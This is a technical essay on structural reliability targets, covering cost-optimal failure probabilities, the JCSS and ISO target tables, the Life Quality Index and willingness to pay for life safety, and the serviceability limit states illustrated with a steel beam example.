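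The choice of interest rate is contentious. Köhler puts the rate for society at 2 to 5 percent and says that private owners, who need not consider future generations, typically use a higher one. In the example, an owner who used 10 percent would choose a β of about 3.45. Rackwitz reports that most economists propose 4 to 6 percent for public decisions, but argues that the rate should stay below the sum of population growth and long-term economic growth, around 2 percent in most industrial countries. Moving from 2 to 5 percent lowers β in the example by only about 0.14. In *Reliability required for heritage structures* (2017), Holický likewise found that the optimum depends mainly on the costs of construction, failure and extra safety, and less on the discount rate.

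Estimating H is harder. It includes damaged property, interrupted business and a sum for deaths and injuries. *Optimal, reliability-based code calibration* (Sørensen, 2002) also counts the benefit that people lose when the structure is gone. The calculation needs only the average harm, because cost rises in proportion to harm. But Köhler warns that the average must be taken over failures, not over ordinary days. A grandstand may be empty most of the year, but it is most likely to collapse when it is full, because the crowd is its main load.

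### Why gross errors drop out

The condition depends on the slope of the probability curve, not its height. Suppose that gross errors add a yearly chance of failure that extra steel would not change. They raise the total cost by the same amount for every X, so the minimum stays at the same X, and the committee can find the best strength without knowing how often such errors occur.

Kübler (2006), in *Applied Decision-Making in Civil Engineering*, shows that this is exact when the harm is much larger than the cost of rebuilding. Otherwise the best failure probability shifts slightly, because when errors destroy structures more often, society also pays for the extra steel more often. The full condition adds the error probability to r + ω. Even errors that destroyed one structure in 1,000 every year would raise this sum from 0.05 to 0.051 and the best failure probability by 2 percent.

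This argument depends on the assumption that extra material gives no protection against errors, though Kübler concedes that it may give some. For example, a thicker beam can survive a missing bar. Suppose errors cause failure with an annual probability of 1 in 10,000, and 10 percent more steel would prevent a tenth of those failures. The computed failure probability that minimises cost in the example then falls by about 5 percent, which barely changes β. Engineers can therefore treat the two problems separately, using material to allow for ordinary variation and checks to deal with errors.

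The slope a still depends on the assumed distributions. When Köhler's bar has a Gumbel load and lognormal strength, a is about 0.30 instead of 0.14, so the cost-minimising failure probability doubles. By comparison, the computed failure probability of the same bar differs 25-fold, so the optimum is less sensitive to the assumed distributions than the reliability of any one design.

### The JCSS and ISO table

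The JCSS used this kind of optimisation to produce a table of nine one-year reliability targets for ultimate limit states, and ISO 2394 contains the same values. Köhler writes in *Target Reliability II* that the calculation behind them used one strength variable and one load variable, with enough scatter to represent a whole class of structures.

| Relative cost of safety | Minor consequences | Moderate consequences | Large consequences |
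|---|---|---|---|
| Large | 3.1 (1 in 1,000) | 3.3 (1 in 2,100) | 3.7 (1 in 9,300) |
| Normal | 3.7 (1 in 9,300) | 4.2 (1 in 75,000) | 4.4 (1 in 185,000) |
| Small | 4.2 (1 in 75,000) | 4.4 (1 in 185,000) | 4.7 (1 in 770,000) |

JCSS marks the central value, 4.2, as the most common design situation. The columns follow the ratio ρ, which is (C₀ + H)/C₀ in the notation above. The minor class (ρ below 2) includes farm buildings, silos and masts, the moderate class (2 to 5) includes offices and flats, and the large class (5 to 10) includes main bridges, theatres and hospitals. *Optimal and acceptable reliabilities for structural design* (Fischer, Barnardo-Viljoen and colleagues, 2019) explains that ISO combined these targets with separate minimum values because minimising total cost does not guarantee an acceptable level of safety for people.

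The table stops at a ρ of 10. Above that, if H is also large in absolute terms, JCSS calls the consequences extreme and recommends a full cost-benefit analysis, which might show that the structure should not be built at all. The condition on H excludes cases too small to need such an analysis, such as a 2,000-euro rack holding 40,000 euros' worth of wine, which has a ρ of 21.

It isn't obvious how an analysis of this kind could ever advise against building, since the cost of guarding against greater harm grows only with its logarithm. Gross errors supply a reason. They do not affect the best amount of steel, but the loss they cause grows in direct proportion to the harm. Take a structure with a 1 in 10,000 chance a year of failing from causes that extra material cannot prevent, and let the harm be 300 times its construction cost. At 3 percent interest, the present value of that loss is

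300 × 0.0001 / 0.03 = 1

times the construction cost. The structure is then worth building only if its benefits cover twice its price, plus upkeep. Rackwitz sets the general test, that the benefit minus the costs of construction and failure must be positive for everyone involved, including the owner, the users and society.

### Does the table follow from the formula?

Dividing the costs in the optimum by C₀ gives

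P = a·(C₁/C₀)·(r + ω) / ρ

so the best probability should fall in proportion as ρ rises. With a middle value from each column, ρ goes from 1.5 to 3.5 to 7.5, a fivefold rise from minor to large consequences. In the normal-cost row of the table, the probability falls twentyfold.

The comparison below sets the unknown costs so that the formula matches the central value of 4.2. It also includes Rackwitz's 2000 table, as reproduced in *Target reliability indices for existing quay walls* (Roubos, Allaix and colleagues, 2019).

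| Annual β at normal or moderate cost | Minor | Moderate | Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formula, with ρ of 1.5, 3.5 and 7.5 | 4.0 | 4.2 | 4.4 |
| JCSS and ISO | 3.7 | 4.2 | 4.4 |
| Rackwitz, 2000 | 3.1 | 3.7 | 4.3 |

The formula agrees with the JCSS for moderate and large consequences and differs from it only for minor ones. It gives a target β of about 3.9 even for a structure whose collapse would do no harm beyond the cost of rebuilding it (ρ = 1).

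The shape of the probability curve does not explain the gap, because the predicted fall is still a little under fivefold with lognormal strength and load instead of the exponential curve. Rounding explains some of it. The nine cells contain only six different values, which the JCSS also gives as rounded probabilities such as 10⁻⁴ and 5 × 10⁻⁶. Rounding could therefore make a true ratio of ten appear as twenty, but not a ratio of five. The formula predicts the same fall from minor to large consequences in every row, so rounding or the committee's judgement must also be why the fall is about ninefold where safety is expensive and tenfold where it is cheap.

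The table's origin probably explains most of this. Holický traces the JCSS values to Rackwitz's study, where each step up in consequences lowers the target failure probability roughly tenfold. The formula gives the same result if harm rises tenfold at each step. The Nordic table of 1978 also had steps of about a factor of ten. The ρ boundaries are much closer together, so the JCSS seems to have combined narrow classes of harm with targets derived from wide ones.

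Harm that ρ omits could also contribute. JCSS counts only "direct failure costs", and Holický objects that this wording leaves it unclear whether there are also indirect costs. If the barn's ratio stayed at 1.5, a theatre with a ρ of 7.5 would need a true ratio of 30 to justify a twentyfold fall in failure probability. For a theatre that cost 20 million euros, the missing harm would be 450 million euros. Deaths in a full theatre could plausibly account for that if the committee valued each one at several million euros, but then ρ would no longer describe the difference between the classes.

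The table's values are best read as rounded judgements, which cost calculations support better in the middle of the table than at its edges. JCSS calls them tentative.

### Uncertainty, short lives and existing structures

In Köhler's background model for the table, strength and load are lognormal, with coefficients of variation of 0.15 and 0.30 respectively. The model can be used to test the JCSS's advice on special cases. The figures below assume a ρ of 3.5, interest of 3 percent, a life of 50 years unless stated otherwise, and a C₁ chosen so that the starting β is 4.2.

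- Where the scatter of load or strength exceeds 40 percent, JCSS recommends a lower target because high reliability becomes prohibitively expensive. Doubling the scatter of the load to 0.60 lowers the best β to 3.9, even though the member must be about twice as strong.
- A ten-year life lowers the best β by only about 0.2, which is less than the reduction of half a class or a full class that the JCSS allows.
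- For an existing structure that costs ten times as much to strengthen as a new one, the best β falls to about 3.7.

Roubos and colleagues point out that an existing structure has two reliability thresholds. The higher one is the level to which the owner should strengthen the structure once work begins. At the lower one, the risk of doing nothing equals the full cost of a repair, including the cost of starting work. A quay wall between the two is weaker than a repaired wall should be, but is still not worth repairing.

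### How expensive is "normal"?

The table sets numerical boundaries for its consequence columns but not for its cost rows. JCSS describes normal cost by coefficients of variation between 0.1 and 0.3 for loads and strengths and an ordinary design life, without giving a price. Köhler argues that without a clear definition any choice of target remains ambiguous, which is inconsistent with the rigour of the rest of a reliability analysis. An engineer who classes the cost of safety as high instead of normal lowers the target β for an office from 4.2 to 3.3.

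In Köhler's background model, the three targets in the moderate column are optimal if raising the ratio of average strength to average load by one unit costs 13 percent, 0.3 percent and 0.13 percent of the construction cost. The "large" cost is therefore about forty times the normal one, while the "small" cost is a third to a half of the normal one. The normal figure is also very low, since making a member 10 percent stronger would add only about an eighth of one percent to the cost of the building. This is possible if most of the price is cladding, services and labour, and Köhler advises designers to vary whichever dimension adds safety at the lowest cost. But a mast or a silo is nearly all structure, so making it 10 percent stronger would add a much larger percentage to its cost.

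Köhler's remedy, developed with Michele Baravalle, is to replace the classes with a plot. The engineer estimates one ratio,

(C₀ + H) / (C₁(r + ω))

and reads off the best β. With the scatter of the background model, a ratio of 1,000 gives about 3.5, 10,000 gives 4.0 and 100,000 gives 4.5. The obvious reply is that nobody knows H or C₁ accurately. That matters less than one would expect, since an estimate that is wrong by a factor of two changes β by only about 0.15. A rough calculation is therefore safer than a choice between two adjectives.

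A harder problem is that one simple model has to represent many kinds of member. In the model, strength rises in proportion to the material added, but a rectangular beam that is 10 percent deeper is about 21 percent stronger in bending, so extra safety costs roughly half as much as the model predicts. *Effect of decision parameter efficiency on target reliability* (Way, de Koker and Viljoen, 2022) reports that, in earlier research on damage in normal use, generic and case-specific optimisation gave different targets. For an unusual structure, the engineer would do better to work out that structure's own costs.

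### Should the Eurocode classes include cost?

The three classes in EN 1990:2002 are based on the harm from failure, not on the cost of preventing it. In 2023, Vrouwenvelder listed the explicit cost of safety measures among the open questions for code writers. Leaving this cost out is hard to defend under the formula, because the optimal failure probability depends as much on C₁ as on C_f.

Some practical arguments support CEN's practice. A designer can usually tell whether people will be under a roof, but seldom knows what share of the final price an extra unit of strength would take up. If a code lowered its target where safety is expensive, owners would have a reason to claim that it is. The largest differences in the cost of safety are also between groups of structures that already have their own rules, such as existing structures and buildings designed for earthquakes.

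CEN also errs towards too much safety, which is the less costly mistake. Its annual targets of 4.2, 4.7 and 5.2 match the JCSS's small-cost row for minor consequences and exceed it for the other two classes, so CEN in effect treats safety as cheap for every structure. Holický noted the same difference. For an ordinary building, a target of 4.7 instead of 4.2 makes failure ten times less likely, and in the first example of this kind a design that was ten times too safe wasted about 1 percent of the construction cost. For heavy structures, most of the difference between the CEN and JCSS targets comes from the conversion between reference periods.

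One percent of construction costs across a continent is still a large sum. Because the Eurocode classes don't take the cost of safety into account, they also give designers no reason to make a structure safer when doing so is cheap. JCSS recommends a higher reliability class where load and strength both vary by less than 10 percent, as in many structures that carry mostly their own weight, because designers can reach it with very little effort.

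## How much should society spend on structures to save a life?

The design with the lowest total cost can still be too dangerous for the people inside, because the calculation includes only the costs someone enters. Lentz (2007), in *Acceptability of Civil Engineering Decisions Involving Human Consequences*, points out that an owner counts deaths as a cost only when liable for them.

Knibbe, Steenbergen and colleagues (2025), in *Using the Life Quality Index as indicator for Social Life Cycle Assessment*, give an example in which the cheapest design is far less safe than their life-safety test requires. They sized a five-metre steel beam for an office and assumed one death for every hundred failures. The beam with the lowest lifetime cost, 508 euros, has a 1 in 450 chance of failing each year. The smallest beam that passes that test costs 625 euros and has an annual failure probability of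 about 1 in 77,000 (β = 4.2).

One assumption widens the gap. Knibbe and colleagues put the cost of a failure, beyond replacing the beam, at only 100 euros. A collapsed office floor would cost far more, and the cheapest beam would then be much stronger. (Their formula for the failure probability also has one ratio upside down. Correcting it would let both beams have about a quarter less bending strength, but barely changes the two probabilities.)

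### An index of income and life expectancy

To set a minimum level of safety, a code committee has to know how much society should pay for a small reduction in the risk of death. According to Lentz, economists led by Usher began in the 1970s to work out how people trade wealth against length of life, and Lind brought the idea to engineering in 1994. Nathwani, Lind and Pandey developed it into the Life Quality Index (LQI):

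L = G^q × E

G is the country's yearly income (GDP) per person and E is life expectancy at birth. The exponent q is w/(1 − w), where w is the share of their lives that people spend at work. A decision is judged by whether it raises or lowers L, since the size of L has no meaning in itself.

The exponent comes from an argument about working hours set out by Rackwitz. Suppose the value of a life is income to the power a times free time to the power 1 − a. If people work a fraction w of their lives, their income is proportional to w and the fraction 1 − w is free. When they choose the hours that suit them best, w equals a, so w measures how they weigh money against time. The value of a life is then proportional to G^w × E^(1−w). Raising this to the power 1/(1 − w) gives the index without changing which options rank higher.

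Taking small changes in the index gives

dL/L = q × dG/G + dE/E

A safety measure usually lowers income a little and raises life expectancy a little. It is acceptable if the percentage change in life expectancy plus q times the percentage change in income is not negative. If q is 0.2, a 1 percent gain in life expectancy is worth up to 5 percent of income.

The societal willingness to pay (SWTP) follows from this condition. Life tables show how much life expectancy rises when the yearly death rate falls slightly. If C is the relative gain in life expectancy per unit of reduction in the death rate, then

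SWTP = (G/q) × C

For the Netherlands, Knibbe and colleagues use an income of 60,000 euros, a q of 0.1 and a C of 11. Suppose a measure lowers everyone's yearly risk of death by 1 in 100,000. Life expectancy rises by 0.011 percent, which is worth 0.11 percent of income, or 66 euros a year. Among 100,000 people, the measure prevents one death a year on average, and together they should be willing to pay 6.6 million euros a year for it. Köhler stresses that this sum is not the price of a person, because it comes from tiny changes in the risk to many people.

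The derivation assumes that people choose their working hours freely, which few employees can do. The result is also sensitive to q. Using Rackwitz's average value of 0.19 would reduce the Dutch sum from 6.6 million euros to 3.5 million.

### How ISO turns the sum into a minimum reliability

ISO sets out its life-safety criterion in an informative annex. The designer has to keep strengthening the structure until the next addition would cost more than the SWTP for each life it saves. Let X be the ratio of average strength to average load, and let N be the number of deaths expected in a failure. The other symbols are those of the cost calculation: C₁ is the price of one more unit of X, r is the interest rate and ω is the yearly rate at which structures become obsolete. The condition is

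−dP/dX ≤ K₁, where K₁ = C₁(r + ω) / (SWTP × N)

The left side is how much one more unit of X lowers the yearly failure probability. The numerator of K₁ is the yearly cost of that unit, and the denominator is what society would pay to prevent the deaths in one failure. According to Köhler, private owners must use society's interest rate here, even if they use a higher one for their own calculations.

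The condition for the lowest total cost has the same form, but with C₀ + H, the cost of rebuilding plus the other harm, in place of SWTP × N. The life-safety minimum is therefore stricter whenever SWTP × N is larger than C₀ + H. For the Dutch beam, SWTP × N is 66,000 euros and C₀ + H is about 390 euros, a ratio of about 170. The failure probabilities of the two beams differ by about the same factor.

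Faber (2023), in *Formal Criteria Derived from Bayesian Decision Analysis*, lists ISO's minimum values for one year:

| Relative life-saving cost | K₁ | Minimum annual β | Annual chance of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large | 10⁻³ to 10⁻² | 3.1 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Medium | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ | 3.7 | 1 in 9,300 |
| Small | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 4.2 | 1 in 75,000 |

These three numbers are the same as those in the minor-consequences column of the JCSS table of cost-optimal targets. The cost-optimal target can still fall below the minimum because the JCSS compares the cost of extra safety with the cost of the building, while ISO compares it with the value of the lives at risk.

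Suppose a village hall costs 2 million dollars and one more unit of X adds 0.3 percent, or 6,000 dollars, which is a normal cost on the JCSS scale. If the owner counts no deaths and other losses are small, the target is 3.7. If a collapse would kill five people and the SWTP is 2.8 million dollars, the life-saving cost must also be checked. At a yearly rate of 5 percent (r + ω), the 6,000 dollars becomes 300 dollars a year. Dividing that by five times the SWTP, or 14 million dollars, gives a K₁ of about 2 × 10⁻⁵. The life-saving cost is therefore small, and the minimum is 4.2.

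Sykora, Holicky and colleagues (2018), in *Human safety criteria for risk-based structural design*, work out a case with ten expected deaths. The interest rate is 3 percent, the structure lasts 50 years, the SWTP is 5.1 million Swiss francs, and one more unit of X costs 32,000 francs. Then

K₁ = 32,000 × 0.05 / (5,100,000 × 10) ≈ 3.1 × 10⁻⁵

which again puts the minimum β at 4.2. With lognormal strength and load and the scatter in Köhler's background model, the exact answer is about 4.3, so ISO's rounding matters little here.

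### Is a minimum the right use of the index?

Van Coile and Pandey argue in *Investments in structural safety* that engineers misuse the LQI when they treat it only as a lower limit. The index is meant to maximize life quality, and a project that merely avoids lowering life quality can fall far short of the maximum.

Their example is a town of 200,000 people whose dams are in such bad shape that it has a 10 percent chance of flooding each year. A flood would kill 50 people on average and cause 50 million dollars of damage. If the only requirement is that a new dam must not lower the index, any height from 4.01 to 17.04 metres passes. On the same figures, a 4.01-metre dam leaves a 1 in 11 chance of a flood each year, while the best height, about 5.7 metres, reduces the chance to about 1 in 950.

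The result of the test also depends on the starting point. If the old dams had a 1 percent chance of failing instead of 10 percent, no new dam would pass, because every height would cost more than it saved. The same final design could therefore pass or fail depending on which repairs the town had made first.

ISO's version avoids most of this criticism because it judges each addition of strength rather than the project as a whole. For the same dam, it requires a height of about 5.6 metres, close to the best height. The small difference comes from leaving out the material damage that a stronger structure avoids, a practice Van Coile and Pandey also object to. Bushinskaya and Timashev (2023), in *Reliability based design of civil and industrial engineering structures*, explain that this damage is left out because avoiding it is a financial gain from better safety, and so not part of what society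 pays to save lives. Van Coile and Pandey argue that a measure which pays for itself in avoided damage saves lives at no net cost, so society should always take it.

They also prove that the design with the lowest total cost is the one with the highest LQI if society makes the decision and values each death at the SWTP. A separate minimum is then unnecessary, since the cost of failure already includes SWTP × N, but it is needed when the decision-maker leaves deaths out or values them at less than the SWTP. Pandey, van Coile and Nathwani (2023), in *Life Quality Index for Optimizing a Safety Improvement Program*, likewise find that maximising the LQI gives a higher target than minimising costs without counting lives.

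### Rich and poor countries

The ISO values of the SWTP, which Faber reproduces, use incomes from 2008. The table gives them in thousands of dollars, adjusted for purchasing power.

| Country | Income per person (dollars) | SWTP at 2% interest | At 3% | At 4% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Australia | 35,624 | 4,840 | 4,298 | 3,843 |
| Norway | 49,416 | 3,937 | 3,500 | 3,129 |
| United States | 42,809 | 3,187 | 2,833 | 2,542 |
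| China | 5,515 | 353 | 314 | 279 |
| India | 2,721 | 175 | 156 | 139 |
| Mali | 1,043 | 54 | 48 | 43 |

Australia ranks above Norway, despite its lower income, because the formula also includes working time and the ages of the population. These values assume that a measure lowers everyone's risk of death by the same amount. Bushinskaya and Timashev consider this assumption right for structures because stronger ones usually protect people of all ages equally. If the risk instead falls by the same percentage at every age, the American value at 2 percent drops from 3.2 to 2.5 million dollars.

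The Dutch figure of 6.6 million euros uses 2023 data, and ISO's value for the Netherlands at 2 percent is 3.8 million dollars. Higher incomes explain only part of the increase, because Knibbe and colleagues did not discount future years of life and used a lower q than Rackwitz. Rackwitz's estimate for a typical rich country in 2002, by a different calculation, was about 500,000 dollars. He reports that studies based on wages in dangerous jobs, spending on safety devices, and surveys gave values from under 1 million to over 10 million dollars.

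A tenfold error in the SWTP changes the minimum β by only about 0.5. But the SWTP is nearly sixty times higher in the United States than in Mali. Suppose the same hall stood in both countries, with ten deaths expected if it failed and a yearly cost of 1,600 dollars for one more unit of X. At 3 percent interest, the American hall could have a failure probability of up to about 1 in 60,000 a year, and the Malian hall up to about 1 in 1,100.

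Rackwitz responds to this kind of objection by arguing that spending more than the index justifies leads to more deaths, because the same money would save more people elsewhere. A country as poor as Mali can probably prevent more deaths with clinics than with thicker beams. Lower local building costs would also narrow the gap between the halls. Rackwitz's argument is weaker when the money would not otherwise go to clinics, for example when a foreign company pays for a factory. Faber asks whether aid donors should apply the preferences of rich countries when they spend money in poor ones. He presents one possible answer, which is to calculate a single SWTP for the whole world. He also reports a study in which the LQI fitted the behaviour of countries with 70 percent of the world's population, so it may misdescribe what the rest prefer.

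Rackwitz does not allow such differences within a country. He argues that democratic equality requires using average incomes and life expectancies, so a block of flats in a poor district must be as safe as one in a rich district. The only reason he gives for not applying this principle across borders is that each society can spend only what it has.

The interest rate matters much less than national income. Raising the rate from 2 to 4 percent in the United States lowers the SWTP by a fifth and raises r + ω from 0.04 to 0.06, so K₁ nearly doubles and the minimum β falls by about 0.14. The change can be larger under the three ISO classes, because the minimum β for a structure near a boundary may drop from 4.2 to 3.7. An engineer can avoid this jump by calculating β directly from K₁.

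### Many deaths at once

The LQI gives a death the same weight whether one person dies or a hundred die together. Many safety authorities do not. They set limits on group risk of the form

F ≤ a × N^(−k)

where F is the yearly frequency of accidents with N or more deaths. If k is 1, an accident that kills ten times as many people must be ten times rarer. If k is 2, it must be a hundred times rarer, which expresses a special aversion to large accidents. ISO's 1998 edition gave an example with k at 2.

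The table compares the two approaches. The LQI columns use the costs from Sykora and colleagues' case and Köhler's background model, and vary only the number of deaths. The last two columns use a limit that Sykora and colleagues quote from fib, the International Federation for Structural Concrete, for a main member of an existing road bridge, with a = 5 × 10⁻⁴ and k = 2.

| Expected deaths | β, LQI | Yearly chance of failure, LQI | β, fib | Yearly chance of failure, fib |
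|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.8 | 1 in 12,000 | 3.3 | 1 in 2,000 |
| 10 | 4.3 | 1 in 110,000 | 4.4 | 1 in 200,000 |
| 100 | 4.8 | 1 in 1 million | 5.3 | 1 in 20 million |

The expected number of deaths per year is almost the same in all three rows under the LQI, but under the fib limit it is a hundred times lower for the large accident than for the small one. Sykora and colleagues note that the fib limit can require higher reliability for an old bridge than ISO requires for a new one, even though strengthening an old bridge costs more. They attribute this mainly to the value of k.

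Critics argue that limits on group risk lack a sound theoretical basis and ignore the cost of safety. The total risk these limits permit also depends on what the authority applies them to. If it applies one limit to each bridge, a country with a thousand bridges may have a thousand times the risk that the limit seems to allow. A risk-neutral rule is simpler to defend, since a death matters equally whether it occurs in a small accident or a large one.

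Large accidents can still do harm that a death count doesn't measure, for instance when a town loses most of its working population. Van Coile and Pandey accept a related exception. They think any possibility of ruin should be removed first, because they consider decisions based on average losses rational only where ruin is impossible.

### The person on their own

A second objection is that, under the LQI, someone alone in a building gets less protection than someone in a crowd, because strengthening the building saves fewer lives for the same money. Sykora and colleagues note that critics may find such differences unethical. A limit on individual risk would cap each person's yearly chance of death from structural failure, whatever the cost. Sykora and colleagues give one in a million as a typical cap.

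For example, an office worker might be in the building a fifth of the time and have a 30 percent chance of dying if it collapsed around them. The building's failure probability then has to be below

0.000001 / (0.2 × 0.3) ≈ 1.7 × 10⁻⁵

a year, a β of about 4.15. That is almost the same as ISO's minimum where life-saving is cheap. Where it is expensive, as in many old buildings, ISO's minimum is only 3.1, and the same worker would face a yearly risk of about 6 in 100,000, sixty times the cap. An individual limit therefore adds most protection for people in existing buildings. It adds little on a bridge, which each person crosses in seconds. Vrouwenvelder observes that structural codes look mainly at the total number of lives lost, and that national limits on individual risk may sometimes be stricter.

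Faber argues that no level of risk to life is acceptable in itself, because nobody may deliberately take the life of a known person, and picking an unknown person out of a group is no better. Only decisions can be acceptable, and he judges them by whether society spends its money where it saves lives efficiently. This explains why the LQI contains no cap on risk, but it is little help to the worker in the old building, who bears a risk that others judged too expensive to remove.

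### When accepted practice is safer than the index

The LQI can also allow more risk than engineers now accept. In *Target reliabilities for key members in building structures* (2025), Hingorani and colleagues warn that this can happen with key members, whose failure could kill many people. A companion paper, *Combined strategies to achieve robust structures* (2025), describes a key member as one on which the strength and stability of all or part of a structure depend. A ground-floor column under several storeys of flats is an example.

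The table above shows how such a difference can arise. With a hundred expected deaths, the LQI gives a target annual β of 4.8, while CEN's value for its highest class is 5.2, which makes failure about ten times less likely. For key members, Hingorani and colleagues therefore recommend targets in line with accepted practice. They calculate the risk to life implied by current Eurocode designs and derive annual targets from it. They pay particular attention to the correlation between failures in successive years, which is strongest in members that mostly carry the building's own weight.

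Like all calibration to past practice, this method preserves any needless strength in present designs. But the waste is small, since a building has few key members. Too little strength could kill a hundred people in one collapse, and the LQI's estimate of the right level depends on uncertain figures for the SWTP and the number of deaths.

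## Why are targets lower for damage that does not threaten life?

When a floor sags enough to crack the plaster wall standing on it, nobody is in danger. The life-safety minimum therefore does not apply, and the only reasons to stiffen the floor are money, comfort and appearance. By JCSS's definition, a serviceability failure involves no loss of life or limb. CEN's list of such failures includes sagging that damages finishes or looks bad, vibration that bothers people or machines, and cracking that shortens a structure's life.

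### Damage that stays and effects that pass

BSI's edition of EN 1990 defines a serviceability limit state as irreversible if some of the consequences remain after the load is removed, and reversible if none do. A partition that cracks during a crowded office party stays cracked, and a steel beam loaded beyond its yield point keeps a permanent sag. The limit state is reversible when a floor dips under the same party and springs back, or when a footbridge trembles only while a group walks across.

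The same movement can do lasting harm in one place and none in another. A beam that dips 15 millimetres does no lasting harm in an open-plan office, but it may ruin a brittle wall built on it. Some damage is also partly reversible. Viljoen (2021), in *Risk-based infrastructure design and assessment*, describes research on leakage from concrete tanks whose cracks can seal themselves, so the leak may stop even though the structure has cracked.

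### The targets

| Limit state | Annual β | β over 50 years or the lifetime |
|---|---|---|
| Collapse, CEN's middle class | 4.7 (1 in 770,000) | 3.8 (1 in 14,000) |
| Fatigue, CEN | – | 1.5 to 3.8 |
| Irreversible serviceability, CEN | 2.9 (1 in 540) | 1.5 (1 in 15) |
| Irreversible serviceability, JCSS, small cost of safety | 2.3 (1 in 93) | – |
| Irreversible serviceability, JCSS, normal cost | 1.7 (1 in 22) | – |
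| Irreversible serviceability, JCSS, large cost | 1.3 (1 in 10) | – |
| Reversible serviceability, ISO 2394 (1998) | – | 0 (1 in 2) |

CEN's two targets for irreversible damage, an annual β of 2.9 and a 50-year β of 1.5, are roughly equivalent, since the annual value converts to about 1.35 over 50 years if the years are independent. The JCSS values are far lower. At an annual β of 1.7, a wall has about a 90 percent chance of cracking within 50 years, compared with 7 percent under CEN's 50-year target. JCSS lets engineers vary its values by about 0.3, which is far too little to match CEN's.

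These targets are all lower than those for collapse because the failure probability that minimizes total cost is inversely proportional to the cost of a failure. The JCSS target for the collapse of an ordinary office, an annual β of 4.2, corresponds to a loss of roughly 3.5 times the construction cost. If extra material reduces both risks at the same cost, a β of 2.9 is right for a failure that costs 140 times less, or 2.5 percent of the construction cost, and a β of 1.7 is right for one that costs 0.1 percent. For a building that costs 2 million euros to construct, the repairs would cost 50,000 and 2,100 euros. The first amount might pay for repairing cracked walls on a whole floor, and the second for those in one room.

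Way, McLeod and Viljoen (2023), in *Basis of serviceability limit state target reliability*, found that earlier work described these repair costs only in words, if at all. They say the basis for the usual lifetime targets is obscure (0 for reversible and 1.5 for irreversible limit states). Way, Bakker and colleagues (2025), in *Serviceability limit state target reliability for concrete structures*, redid the calculation with failure costs from research and engineering practice. The annual β that minimised total cost for irreversible damage was between 2.5 and 3.3, depending on the case. This range supports CEN's 2.9, although nobody has documented how code writers arrived at that value. It also implies that all three JCSS values are too low.

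A weakness in the standard cost model may explain part of this. The model, as Way and colleagues described it in 2022, assumes that a member's resistance to serviceability failure is its strength divided by 1.5, and that load and resistance are both lognormal with a coefficient of variation of 30 percent. The serviceability β is then always ln(1.5)/0.415, or about 1.0, below the β for collapse. A member with an annual β of 4.2 against collapse would have about 3.2 against sagging, which exceeds every serviceability target in the table, so sag could never decide the size of a beam in this model. In real buildings it often does, because the sag of an evenly loaded beam grows with the fourth power of its span and the bending stress only with the square.

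Stiffness also costs less to add than the model assumes. Making a solid rectangular beam 10 percent deeper adds about 21 percent to its strength and 33 percent to its stiffness. Van Nierop (2018) studied this kind of mismatch in *Target reliability of concrete structures governed by serviceability limit state design*. For collapse, Way and colleagues found that the mismatch raises the best β by about 0.3 where strength grows with the square of the dimension and by about 0.6 where strength grows with the fourth power.

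Neither JCSS nor CEN's table gives a general target for reversible states. A reliability index is an awkward measure for them because it expresses the chance that the load passes the limit at least once in the period. That is the right event for a plaster wall, where the first crack does the damage. If a floor springs back, one hour past the limit in 50 years hardly matters, and the owner cares how often and for how long the floor exceeds it. ISO's lifetime value of 0 therefore allows an even chance that the load passes the limit at least once.

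### One beam under three load combinations

Designers meet the distinction through the loads they use. In serviceability checks, CEN normally sets every partial factor to 1.0 and varies only how much of the variable load to count, using reduction factors written ψ. With a single variable load Q and a permanent load G, the three combinations are:

- characteristic, G + Q, normally for irreversible effects
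- frequent, G + ψ₁Q, normally for reversible effects
- quasi-permanent, G + ψ₂Q, normally for long-term effects and appearance

In buildings, the load from people and furniture typically exceeds its frequent value 1 percent of the time, or three to four days a year, and its quasi-permanent value about half the time. CEN recommends a ψ₁ of 0.5 and a ψ₂ of 0.3 for offices, and 0.9 and 0.8 for storage rooms, which stay full for long periods.

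Take a steel beam that spans 8 metres and rests freely on its ends. It carries 10 kilonewtons per metre of permanent load and 10 of imposed load. The sag at the middle is

w = 5qL⁴ / (384EI)

where q is the load per metre, L the span, E the stiffness of steel (210,000 newtons per square millimetre) and I a measure of the cross-section's resistance to bending, here 20,000 cm⁴. Each kilonewton per metre then produces 1.27 millimetres of sag.

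| Combination | Load in an office (kN/m) | Sag (mm) | Load in a storage room (kN/m) | Sag (mm) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Characteristic | 10 + 10 = 20 | 25.4 | 20 | 25.4 |
| Frequent | 10 + 5 = 15 | 19.0 | 10 + 9 = 19 | 24.1 |
| Quasi-permanent | 10 + 3 = 13 | 16.5 | 10 + 8 = 18 | 22.9 |

If the client has agreed to a sag limit of 20 millimetres, one four-hundredth of the span, the beam in the office passes the checks for temporary sag and the look of the ceiling but fails the check for permanent damage. It would have to be 27 percent stiffer to pass all three. In the storage room it fails every check. The beam is strong enough, though. If it is 380 millimetres deep, the full ultimate load of 28.5 kilonewtons per metre stresses the steel to about 217 newtons per square millimetre, and even the ordinary grade yields only at 235.

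For damage to partitions, CEN counts only the movement that happens after the partition goes up. If 6 of the 10 kilonewtons of permanent load are already on the beam by then, the 14 kilonewtons of load still to come make it sink another 17.8 millimetres, and the office beam passes after all. A builder can therefore save steel by putting up the walls late. Building a slight upward curve into the beam improves only its appearance. A 10-millimetre curve would cut the visible everyday sag from 16.5 to 6.5 millimetres, but it would not protect the wall, because the beam would still move as much after the wall goes up.

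### Does the check deliver the target?

A roof beam that just meets its sag limit may still miss the reliability target. Suppose its calculated sag under the characteristic combination exactly equals the limit for damaging the ceiling. CEN tells designers to use the average stiffness, and the characteristic snow load has a 2 percent chance of being exceeded in a year. If everything else is as calculated, the ceiling cracks whenever the snow exceeds that load. The annual β is then 2.05 instead of the target of 2.9, and the chance of damage within 50 years is 64 percent instead of 7.

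Real structures usually perform better than this, because cladding stiffens a roof and ceilings often survive slightly more movement than the limit allows. An office floor should also do better than a roof, because its code load has more margin than the snow load. But these reserves are accidental. McLeod (2019) observes that design standards treat serviceability nominally, without extensive probabilistic calibration. However, *Towards optimum design for crack width limit states* reports that current rules for cracks in water-retaining structures seem well calibrated to a β of 1.5, though the formula for predicting crack width is itself one of the main uncertainties.

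### Fatigue and the chance to look

Fatigue lies between the two groups. CEN classes it as an ultimate limit state because a growing crack can eventually break a member. But its 50-year target ranges from 1.5, the same as for a cracked partition, to 3.8, the same as for collapse. The choice depends on how easily people can inspect and repair the detail and how well the structure tolerates damage.

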